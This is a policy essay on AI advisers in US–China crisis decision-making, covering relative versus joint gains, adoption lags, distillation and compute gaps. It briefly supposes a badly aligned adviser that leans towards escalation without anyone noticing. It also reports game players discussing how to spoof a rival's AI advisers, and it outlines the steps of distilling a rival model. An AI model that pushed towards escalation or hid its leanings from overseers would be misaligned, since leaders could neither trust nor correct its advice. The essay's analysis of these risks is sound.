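# What remains of an AI decision advantage when rival states both use AI advisers

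## The decision-advantage claim and the reply that gains cancel

Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise officials and military commanders in crises and wars. These AI advisers are usually built on language models, which are programs that have learned to write from vast amounts of text. They provide assessments, forecasts or options, while people make the decisions. A standard objection to limiting AI advisers in national-security decisions is that a state that limits its own gives up an advantage over rivals that do not. One reply is that the advantage lasts only until the rivals have similar tools, whereas some of the dangers of using AI advisers last longer.

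This debate concerns the United States and China more than any other pair of states. According to a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), strategists in both countries expect AI to allow better and faster decisions, and expect such decisions to determine the outcome of future wars.

### What an AI adviser does in a crisis

Suppose satellite images and intercepted messages show a rival's army moving towards a border. A national leader's staff have to work out what is happening, what the rival intends, how events may unfold and what the leader could do. An AI adviser can do part of each job.

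The National Security Council (NSC) coordinates foreign and defence policy for the US president. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes that NSC staff use language models to summarise past policy debates and draft questions for government departments. The answers would help the staff adjust a menu of options for the president. The CSIS analysts think experienced vendors could build such a system now, and they do not expect it to replace the experts.

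An adviser can also help with warning and forecasting. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2025) and a research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute assessed what current AI systems can contribute to judgements about geopolitical events. Their report is about strategic warning, which means spotting a surprise, such as an attack that an adversary is preparing, early enough to respond. In the border example, the adviser might estimate the probability that the army will cross within a week and give reasons for the estimate.

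Proposing options is the advisory task closest to the decision itself. In a Carnegie Endowment workshop (2024), experts worked through an unfolding crisis over Taiwan. When the organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences, the experts immediately wanted to know more. The organisers concluded that AI systems produce data as well as sift it, so leaders in a crisis would have to spend scarce time weighing and authenticating the new material. This runs against the usual promise of speed, but the tool was imaginary, so the workshop identifies one way advice can slow a leader down without measuring how often that would happen.

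Armed forces already use AI in planning. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, and that AI tools helped planners synthesise intelligence, prioritise targets and assemble strike packages.

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it with no further human decision, while an AI adviser gives its output to a person, who may reject it. US policy makes a similar distinction. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that it does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. In their view, policymakers have neglected these systems on the mistaken assumption that the human role stays intact. The distinction can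 indeed be small in practice, because an officer with two minutes and a ranked list may do little more than approve the first item.

### The claim against restriction

Decision advantage is the ability to understand a situation and decide faster or better than an opponent. Pentagon officials use the phrase in much the same sense, to mean the ability to make informed decisions "quicker and more accurately than an adversary" (Oliverio, 2026, *The Pentagon wants ‘decision advantage.’ Is that enough?*). Because the advantage is relative, a state that decides well, but no better and no faster than its opponent, does not have it.

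*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) makes the clearest official case for speed. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent this memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders on 9 January 2026. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense. Hegseth describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and infers that "speed wins". He wants the department to manage adoption rates, and the time each round of improvement takes, as decisive variables.

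Several orders put the principle into practice. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and Hegseth makes this a primary criterion for buying models. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive requirements that are not set by statute. Hegseth names testing, evaluation and certification among the areas in which officials must clear away "blockers". Within 180 days, new contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use". This last order is aimed at usage policies, the rules an AI company uses to forbid certain applications of its models. Without it, those rules could restrict the government's AI advisers even where Congress had set no limit.

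For a debate about limits, the most important sentence in the memorandum is the one in which Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend. A badly aligned adviser might, for instance, lean towards escalation without anyone asking for it or noticing it in testing. Hegseth gives no estimate of either risk in the published text, and his judgement covers drone swarms and office software as well as crisis advice. Speed is probably worth more to a crew shooting down missiles than to a president with a day to answer an ultimatum, so one could accept the comparison for the crew and still doubt it for the president.

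The memorandum contains the idea of a "decision advantage" but not the term. One of its seven priority projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision) for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it, so the project covers everything from advice to the attack itself. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, which announced the strategy on 12 January, was more explicit and promised AI systems that would "guarantee decision superiority". In April the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* promised "decisive decision advantage over near-peer adversaries", meaning rivals of roughly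 comparable strength.

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies in June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced National Security Memorandum-25. Trump seeks "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" and complains that previous administrations slowed adoption with bureaucracy while competitors kept deploying their own AI. He also orders agencies to test their systems and make sure they are reliable and controllable, but agencies have to do this while putting the newest models into use "without delay".

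Speed and care conflict much less in an older view inside the Pentagon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the department's AI policy in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the January strategy with the same emphasis on timelines and a wartime footing as Hegseth's own. It also explains the reasoning behind the department's 2022 policy on responsible AI, whose drafters expected trustworthy systems to speed adoption by overcoming users' hesitancy. If they were right, some restrictions would make up part of the delay they cause.

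Hegseth asserts that speed wins but offers little argument for it. Annett (2026), a research fellow at the National Defense University writing in a personal capacity, argues the point more fully in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*. Annett observes that events on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks now move faster than unaided people can follow, while AI can combine the data and compare courses of action at that pace. Annett argues that relative advantage therefore shifts to whichever side can act coherently at the speed of its computers, and that a state gains more from tempo than from the slow growth of international norms. Annett accepts that this compresses decision timelines and describes how a state can use AI to narrow an adversary's responses and leave less room for political intervention, though an adversary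 with the same tools can do this too.

### The reply in four premises

The reply that gains cancel builds on that possibility. Its premises are these:

1. The benefit that AI advisers bring against a rival is a relative gain: it exists only while the rival lacks the same tool.
2. The rival will adopt equivalent advisers after some delay, the adoption lag.
3. When the rival has done so, the gain shrinks. It vanishes if both sides have equally good advisers and use them equally well.
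4. Two harms remain. One is shared error, a mistake that both sides' advisers tend to make on the same questions. The other is a loss of deliberation time, the time leaders have left to think after their staff has processed the information and before they must respond.

Defenders of the January strategy have little reason to dispute that rivals will adopt AI. Hegseth orders a simulation project so that US forces "stay ahead of AI-enabled adversaries", and Trump complained in June that competitors had kept deploying AI.

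Hegseth expects rivals to lack several American strengths: computing power, innovation in models, entrepreneurial energy, capital markets, and data from two decades of military and intelligence operations that "no other military can replicate". If he is right, two states could run equally capable models and one would still get better advice, because it could give its model better information and run it more often. The data probably help most when the next operation resembles earlier ones. It is less clear how much they would help an adviser judge a nuclear-armed rival's intentions in a crisis without close precedent. The 30-day rule also weakens the case for a lasting lead, since it ties the department's tools to models that anyone can study from the day of release. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries can extract the logic of those public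 models without breaking into any Pentagon system.

The premise that the gain is relative is too broad. If an adviser correctly identifies a missile warning as a sensor fault, both the state that owns it and the rival state avoid a disastrous mistake. Both keep this benefit when the rival acquires an adviser that can do the same, which makes it a joint gain. The reply that gains cancel applies only to the part of the benefit that consists in being ahead.

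The harms that remain include escalation, which CSET's analysts say AI failures could cause in several ways. An attack on an adversary's AI system might have effects that the attacker did not foresee. A poorly trained or insecure system might give leaders bad information that causes them to escalate without meaning to. Leaders who discover that someone has compromised their system might fear for their own forces and strike early. None of these cases requires both sides to make the same mistake, so we can't tell from them how much of the harm would come from shared mistakes. Shared mistakes would make matters worse if both sides' advisers read defensive preparations as the prelude to an attack, because each side's response would then seem to confirm the other's fears.

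### Less to lose, or more reason to run

Some people conclude from these premises that a state loses less by restricting its AI advisers than opponents of restriction claim, because it gives up only a temporary edge and avoids lasting harms. Others conclude that each side must move faster, because a state has to keep renewing a lead that wears away.

The conclusion that a state loses little by restricting its AI advisers does not fully follow from the claim that gains cancel. Gains cancel when both states have advisers, but if only one state limits its advisers, the rival holds a relative gain for as long as the limit lasts. The premises therefore support a limit that both states keep much better than one that a single state keeps alone. Defending a unilateral limit requires a further premise, either that the rival's advantage would be small or that the state avoids more harm by holding back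 than it suffers by being behind. A payoff table, which shows what each state gets from each pair of choices, can compare the quantities that determine whether either premise is true.

The conclusion that each side must run faster also requires the assumption that falling behind does more harm than the extra errors and lost thinking time that come with haste. Hegseth makes that assumption openly. He expects rivals to adapt and plans to respond by pushing updates "faster than the enemy can adapt." Pointing out that leads are short is therefore not an objection to the January strategy, which includes the 30-day rule for that very reason.

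The two conclusions can both be true. Both states might be better off if neither rushed, even though each would still have reason to rush whatever the other did.

### The Red Queen

Such a contest is usually named after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871). Alice runs with the Queen until she is exhausted, finds herself under the tree where she started, and learns that in this country it takes all the running one can do to stay in the same place. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen used the image to explain a pattern in the fossil record. Within a group of related organisms, long-established lineages seemed about as likely to die out as young ones. Van Valen proposed that a species must keep adapting just to hold its position, because its competitors, predators and parasites keep evolving too.

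A Red Queen dynamic is competition in which each side keeps improving but neither gains on the other. The comparison with biology is imperfect because governments, unlike species, can sometimes agree to slow down.

### Unilateral and reciprocal limits

A unilateral limit is a restriction on AI advisers that one state adopts whatever its rival does. A reciprocal limit is a restriction that each state keeps only as long as the other does. Under a unilateral limit, a state may face a rival with better tools, while under a reciprocal limit that works, it faces a rival with the same restriction. But a reciprocal limit also requires each government to have some way to tell whether the other is complying.

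Congress has considered a narrow unilateral limit. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The prohibition would bind the US military regardless of what China or Russia does. It would leave most AI advisers unrestricted, because a rule about who takes the decision does not obviously cover a system that ranks the options beforehand. The committee did not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI in general.

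CSET's analysts suggest limits that would restrict AI advice more. They would use AI for narrow questions that suit it, leave problems such as reading an adversary's intent to human judgement, and consider excluding AI from some areas altogether. They want the United States to take the first steps and encourage China to take similar precautions. Other proposals are safeguards more than limits. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends, among other measures, placing a responsible-AI officer in military units and keeping records of system flaws and user mistakes. The objection about lost advantage has much less force against these safeguards, because commanders would keep their AI advisers.

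Judging this exchange requires first separating the gains that depend on being ahead from the gains that both sides keep. It then requires estimates of how long a lead in AI advice lasts, how often rival advisers make the same errors, and how much time leaders have left to think when both sides speed up. A payoff table for two states can combine these estimates, and the result can be checked against two earlier races. Only after these steps can a state choose between no limit, a unilateral limit and a reciprocal one, and decide whether a rival's adoption weakens the case against restriction or gives both states another reason to race.

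## Sorting gains over a rival from gains both sides keep

Suppose state A's AI adviser stays the same and its rival, state B, gets an equally good one. The benefits A loses entirely are relative gains, and those it keeps are joint gains. Many benefits shrink without disappearing, and a few grow.

Some notation helps with the mixed cases. Let V(1,0) stand for how well A does when only A has an adviser, V(1,1) for how well it does when both states have one, and V(0,0) for how well it does when neither has. What A gains by being the only adopter, V(1,0) − V(0,0), then has two parts:

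- relative part = V(1,0) − V(1,1)
- joint part = V(1,1) − V(0,0)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose V(0,0) is 0 and an adviser that finds weak points in B's defences is worth 10 to A when only A has one, but 0 when both states do. The relative part is 10 and the joint part is 0. Now suppose an adviser that spots false alarms is worth 6 to A when only A has one and 9 when both states do, because B's false alarms also endanger A. The joint part is then 9 and the relative part is −3, so A is better off when B has one too.

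The test doesn't measure what A would lose by limiting itself unilaterally, which is V(1,1) − V(0,1). Suppose A gains nothing when both states have a target-finding adviser, but being the only state without one is worth −10. A would then lose 10 by giving up its adviser while B kept its own.

### Five things an adviser does

*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) points out that deliberating about going to war depends on assessing current threats, an adversary's likely actions and the consequences of acting or holding back. An AI adviser can contribute to all three assessments, and the test gives different results for different contributions.

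| What A's adviser does | What A loses when B has an equal adviser | What A keeps | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots an opening to strike | Most of the benefit, since B can find and close the same gap | Little, and B now looks for gaps in A's defences | Relative, and possibly a loss for both |
| Predicts B's next move | The bargaining edge of knowing B better than B knows A | Fewer clashes that neither side wanted | Mixed |
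| Warns of attack | A's own chance of surprising B | Time to prepare, and a B with less hope of surprise | Joint, unless A plans to attack |
| Catches a misreading of B | Nothing | Less needless escalation, by B as well as by A | Joint, and larger when both have it |
| Does routine staff work | Any head start in a race to act | Staff hours, and fewer overlooked documents | Mostly joint |

Both sides gain when one catches a false alarm, as they did in 1983. The Soviet early-warning system, Oko, indicated that American missiles were on their way. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recounts how the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. He was right, and Americans benefited as much as Soviet citizens did.

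The same article gives reasons to doubt that AI would make such judgements more common. Developers would have to train a warning system largely on simulated data, because there is no large record of nuclear attacks. An officer who trusted the system too much might also stop looking for its errors. An adviser therefore brings this joint gain only if it catches more misreadings than it causes.

Using AI to spot an opening to strike can leave both rivals worse off. AI could combine data from drones and undersea sensors to track mobile missile launchers and submarines almost in real time. Nuclear states rely on these forces to survive a first strike and retaliate, so a government that fears losing them has a reason to use them early. If A and B both acquire this tracking ability, neither is ahead, but both are more exposed than before. The joint part of the gain is negative, so saying that the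 gains cancel would understate the harm.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) states the general principle that technology reduces either side's incentive to attack if it helps defence more than offence, and increases it if it helps offence more. The paper finds no single answer to whether AI will favour offence or defence in cyber conflict. The answer is probably no simpler for AI advisers, since the same language model can warn of an attack and help to plan one.

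### When being ahead matters

A sceptic could object that joint gains matter little in security policy, because states stay safe by being ahead of their rivals, and equal gains put neither state ahead. International relations scholars debated a version of this objection in the 1980s and 1990s. Realists held that states worry about gaining less than their rivals, while liberal institutionalists held that states care mainly about their own benefit and can therefore cooperate.

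Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the disagreement to the constraints that states face. The states in Powell's game-theoretic model want only to do well for themselves, but they worry about a rival's larger gain when the rival could use it to attack them. If fighting would do little enough damage to make that threat real, a state may turn down a deal that would benefit both sides. If fighting would do too much damage to be worthwhile, the state can accept the same deal. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a commentary for politics students, draws a similar lesson from a 1994 article by Powell: how much states care about relative gains results from their security environment, so it needs to be explained rather than assumed.

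A lead in AI advice should therefore matter most where the leader can use force without unacceptable losses. A slightly better forecast is of little use in an all-out war between two nuclear powers that are confident they can retaliate. It might be more useful in a naval standoff, a blockade or a cyber operation, where using force would bring smaller losses. AI that could find submarines and mobile launchers would change this by reducing the losses a state expects from striking first, which would make a rival's other leads more threatening.

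The 2024 commentary also objects, more radically, that all gains in such disputes are relative. When two states divide something both want, one gets more only if the other gets less. The commentary's example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. India accepted less than it wanted, so the agreement was a relative loss for India, whatever goodwill followed. By this reasoning, an adviser that wins its government a better share of disputed territory brings a purely relative gain. That seems right about the territory, but it leaves out the lives and money that both states would lose by fighting over it.

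### How better information can spare both sides a war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from those losses. Because war is costly, there should normally be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, so a theory of war has to explain why they fail to reach it.

Fearon imagines two states disputing something worth $100, with a war costing each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost. Any division that gives both states more than $30 is better for both than fighting. But if each is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 gives both of them $80.

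The example also shows how over-optimistic the two states can be and still settle peacefully. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r. A will accept no less than 100p − 20 dollars, and B no less than 100r − 20. The $100 can cover both demands only if p + r is at most 1.4. Accurate estimates would add up to 1. If better advice on both sides brought the sum down from 1.5 to 1.1, the states would go from having no settlement both could accept to having a $30 range of them. Both could then avoid the cost of war, which makes the improvement a joint gain.

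Estimates can conflict because war is complicated, and analysts with the same information may reach different conclusions. AI advisers could plausibly help reduce this kind of disagreement. Fearon puts more weight on private information, meaning what a government knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that its rival does not. Governments could share this information to avoid war, but they also have reasons to bluff or hide what they know.

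In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German state secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". An AI adviser would also have struggled to tell whether Russia was serious, because Russia would have used the same words if it had been bluffing. More analysis of such statements adds little. An adviser is more likely to help with evidence that is hard to fake, such as troop movements, although mobilising troops to show resolve can itself bring war closer.

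The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how the same information can benefit both sides while reducing one side's advantage. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even if Japan attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to nearly 1.5. Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them this, and revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. Had a Russian adviser worked out Japan's strength from other evidence, the Tsar might have compromised over Korea and Manchuria, sparing both countries a war. If war had come anyway, Japan would have lost part of its advantage.

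Better information does not help when the obstacle to peace is that neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. They understand each other perfectly and are still in danger. Repeated dealings don't help either, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states competing to build superintelligent AI, and treats such commitment problems as a greater danger than private information. The more an ordinary crisis stems from commitment problems rather than private information, the less the two sides jointly gain from AI advisers.

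Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, that the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly a matter of chance. If so, better advice helps by making war less likely, and it would be hard to identify any particular war that an adviser had prevented.

### What the crisis games found

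CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* applies similar reasoning to AI. Deterrence depends on what each side knows about the other's strength and resolve, so algorithms that reduce uncertainty should, on this view, support it. The paper also expects a state that can process more information to be better at finding "windows of opportunity" and gaining a relative advantage. These claims are in tension because less uncertainty on both sides can benefit both, while a window of opportunity for one state is a danger to the other.

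In early 2023 the analysts ran two tabletop crisis games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players made decisions for Green State, a nuclear power with a treaty ally, Orange State. Orange had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. The players did not know that the organisers had scripted Purple's moves. Purple went from a standoff to limited missile strikes on Orange, and then to conventional strikes across the region that hit Green's satellites, warning radars and airfields.

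The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups, whose briefings differed on only one point. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, which were on a par with Green's. The other group did not know how capable Purple's AI was.

During the standoff, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The groups did not differ significantly in the mix of options or in their average severity, but the informed group chose the mildest kind of signal 10 times and the uninformed group 4 times. Mid-range moves made up 36% of the informed group's choices and 60% of the uninformed group's. Informed players expected Purple's AI to notice weak signals, whereas uninformed players used stronger moves to find out what Purple could do.

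After the regional strikes, the groups did differ significantly. Informed players favoured limited retaliation, while uninformed players chose a heavier conventional response, which some defended as escalating to de-escalate. The two groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear war.

The games can't support CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. With 29 players, a moderate effect could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. The organisers varied what players knew about Purple's AI, but no group faced a rival without AI, so we can't tell from the games what Green would lose if Purple caught up. CSIS acknowledges the small number of players and proposes that future games compare different levels of AI, including none. The games better support the finding that ignorance of a rival's AI can itself lead to escalation, which suggests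 that some openness about AI advisers might benefit both sides.

### Advisers that can predict each other

The more alike two rivals' advisers were, the more easily each state might predict how the other would interpret its actions. Suppose state A wants to move air-defence batteries closer to its border with state B. A's staff could describe the move to their own adviser as B's analysts would see it, and ask what B would probably conclude. If the answer was that A was preparing to attack, A could change the plan or explain it to B beforehand.

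The idea is speculative but has some support. In the CSIS games, players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI wanted each side to understand the other's capabilities, and thought this would make the crisis more stable. Similar reasoning should also help in theory. Fearon relies on the economist John Harsanyi's argument that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, and two copies of one model may come closer to this than two national staffs do. The copies would still have different secret files, so their similarity could remove only disagreements that come from reasoning differently about shared evidence. Similar advisers may also make the same mistakes, and A's rehearsal would then fail to reveal B's error.

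A state could also use the rehearsal to deceive. B could test many versions of a military exercise on its own adviser until it found one that looked harmless, then use it to hide an attack. Players in the CSIS games discussed ways to spoof and confuse the AI applications that help a rival's leaders analyse a crisis, hoping to gain leverage without causing escalation. But leaders who know that a rival can fool their adviser have less reason to trust it when it rates an exercise as harmless, and they may also lose the joint gain from its accurate reassurances.

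A state that can predict its rival accurately can also exploit it. In one of Fearon's models, A seizes part of what is in dispute, and B must either accept the loss or fight. If A knows how much B will tolerate, A takes exactly that much. With $100 at stake, even odds of winning and a war that costs each side $20, B will settle for $30, so A takes $70. The two states avoid war, but A gets the whole $40 they save by not fighting. Giving B an equal adviser would not correct this, because A's advantage in the model comes from moving first. B might have kept more if A had been unsure of B's resolve and afraid of taking too much. B therefore has a reason to make itself harder to predict, and if it succeeds, the risk of war by miscalculation returns.

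### Where the premise holds

The premise that advisory gains are relative fits attack planning and hard bargaining well. It is wrong for false alarms and for warning between states that do not intend to attack each other, because in those cases a government should want its rival's adviser to be good. Officials can use this to check any claimed joint gain. If they would be alarmed to learn that the rival had the same tool, the benefit they have in mind is probably relative.

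This creates a difficulty for both sides of the debate about restriction. The Pentagon's case for adopting AI quickly rests on speed and superiority over adversaries, which are the benefits a rival can most easily cancel by adopting AI too. But a general ban on AI advisers would also give up benefits that survive the rival's adoption. Nobody has measured how much of an adviser's value comes from advantage over a rival. The reply that gains cancel is largely right about the size of the lasting gain if most of the value comes from finding targets and outmanoeuvring an opponent, but largely wrong if most of it comes from avoiding mistakes and the advisers are accurate and hard to deceive. The value of an advantage over a rival also depends on how long the rival takes to catch up, since a five-year lead could decide a war that a three-month lead would not.

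## Estimating how long a lead in AI advice lasts

How long a state's lead in AI advice lasts depends on what its rival still has to acquire. The rival needs a model of similar quality. Its staff have to connect the model to secret data and fit it into their procedures, and its commanders have to learn when to rely on it. The adoption lag therefore has three parts:

- The model lag is the time the rival takes to obtain a model as good as the leader's.
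- The integration lag is the extra time it needs, compared with the leader, to connect a model to secret data and staff procedure.
- The use lag is the extra time its commanders need to become skilled with an adviser and willing to use it.

The integration and use lags can be negative, because they are differences between the two states. Suppose Chinese companies match an American model six months after its release, but Chinese forces need only two years to put a model of that quality to good use, while American forces need three. China then benefits two and a half years after the American release, six months before the United States does.

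### How far apart the models are

By most measures, the best Chinese models are a few months behind the best American ones. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, put the top US model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. According to Elbaum, the gap was 17% in 2023. A 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and by the chess rating formula, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Stanford HAI warns that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

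To estimate how long its lead will last, a government needs the gap measured in time rather than as a percentage. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it in days. Open-weight models have parameters that anyone can download, so an army could run one on its own secure computers. The strongest of them are Chinese. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the date on which a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index built for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

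The size of the lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. If a company's model is L months behind at release and its next one comes T months later, the lag grows from L to about L + T before it drops again, and averages L + T/2. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With L at two months and T at six, Moonshot's lag would grow from two months to eight and average five. China's overall lag should be somewhat shorter, because other Chinese companies release models in between.

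Other measurements give similar results. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed models since January 2026 on its general index of ability. The lag in cybersecurity is longer, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch analysis from October 2026 that compared closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute tested slightly older Chinese models and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

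Public tests may make the followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model would handle an unfamiliar crisis. Other evidence suggests a smaller gap. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on another widely used index at its launch in October, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

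None of these tests measures how well a model judges whether a rival is bluffing. The cybersecurity results suggest that the lag can differ by several months between skills, so the figures for general ability are only a rough guide to the lag in crisis advice.

### How distillation shortens the model lag

Chinese companies have stayed close partly through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A company could do it in these steps:

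1. It opens accounts with the teacher's provider and sends a very large number of prompts on the skills it wants, such as programming or the analysis of long documents.
2. It saves the teacher's answers, along with any reasoning that the teacher displays.
3. It discards the answers it can tell are bad, such as programs that do not run.
4. It trains the student on the rest. For each prompt x and saved answer y, training adjusts the student's parameters to raise p(y | x), the probability that the student would itself write y in reply to x. In mathematical terms, it minimises the sum of −log p(y | x) over all the saved pairs.
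5. It tests the student, finds the subjects on which it is still weak, and collects more answers on those.

Distillation saves time because the teacher model's developers have already done the slow part, which is discovering how to produce good answers. Elbaum points out that the student model's developers need only the teacher's outputs, so keeping a model's parameters secret does not prevent distillation.

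Elbaum's example is a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable student model for $600, but the description reverses the roles. The Stanford team used an OpenAI model as the teacher and Meta's Llama as the student, so the $600 paid only for the last stage of training a model on which Meta had already spent far more. Distillation makes catching up cheaper, but a company still needs a good model of its own to start from and the chips to train it.

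Distillation also cannot start until the teacher model's answers are available, so it shortens the lag without removing it. A student model trained only on one teacher's answers would have difficulty overtaking that teacher. Distillation does little to shorten the integration lag, because a public model's answers contain none of the secret reports that a government adds to its own adviser.

The US government and American companies are now trying to block this route. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, summarised in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Since 19 November, data centres in Malaysia,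 Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil have needed an American licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users, with 90 days' grace for existing sites. Moonshot had relied on foreign data centres for most of its access to chips from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer.

These measures have begun to delay major Chinese releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the interval between its releases to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. With 12 months between releases, Moonshot's average lag would rise from five months to eight, even if each new model were still only two months behind at release. In October, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the gap between the best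 American and Chinese models could widen to nine months, from between three and six, if distillation became impossible, Parekh reports.

Distillation is still possible. Chinese developers have turned to Google's models since OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their controls, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Blocking distillation would have its full effect only if every American company did it, because developers can train on the outputs of whichever strong model remains accessible.

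### The compute gap

The first argument that American leads last is based on compute, the processing power available to train and run models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year, but described the American advantage in the number and quality of AI chips as more durable.

Later measurements support the point about chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among China's largest AI data centres. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site's capacity equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, a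 SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

About 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Somala and Bye (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much total compute as Nvidia, and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei's shortage of fast memory should ease, but Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold in 2026 to ninefold in 2028.

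The chip gap matters less for advice to leaders than for other military uses of AI. If one copy of a large model needed 16 H100-class chips, Horinger could run about 5,000 copies at once. A head of government and a few hundred staff would need far fewer, but an army that wanted to examine every frame of drone video, or simulate a campaign a million times, could use far more. Scarce compute also slows the training of the next model, but the model lag already includes that effect, so counting the chip gap again would exaggerate the American lead.

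### Adoption capacity

A better reason to expect lasting leads is that armies differ in how well they absorb new technology. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. He called this adoption-capacity theory. Expensive innovations that fit existing organisations spread to rich states. When an innovation is cheap but requires deep reorganisation, it spreads to forces that can change, and established powers may fall behind.

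By the theory's measures, AI advisers look cheap to acquire but disruptive to the organisations that use them. Private companies have paid to develop the models, and Moonshot and Z.ai give theirs away. Using an adviser well may mean changing who writes assessments, who checks them and how much a junior officer may question a senior one. The theory therefore suggests a short lag before a rival gets a comparable model, and a much longer and less predictable lag before it uses the model well.

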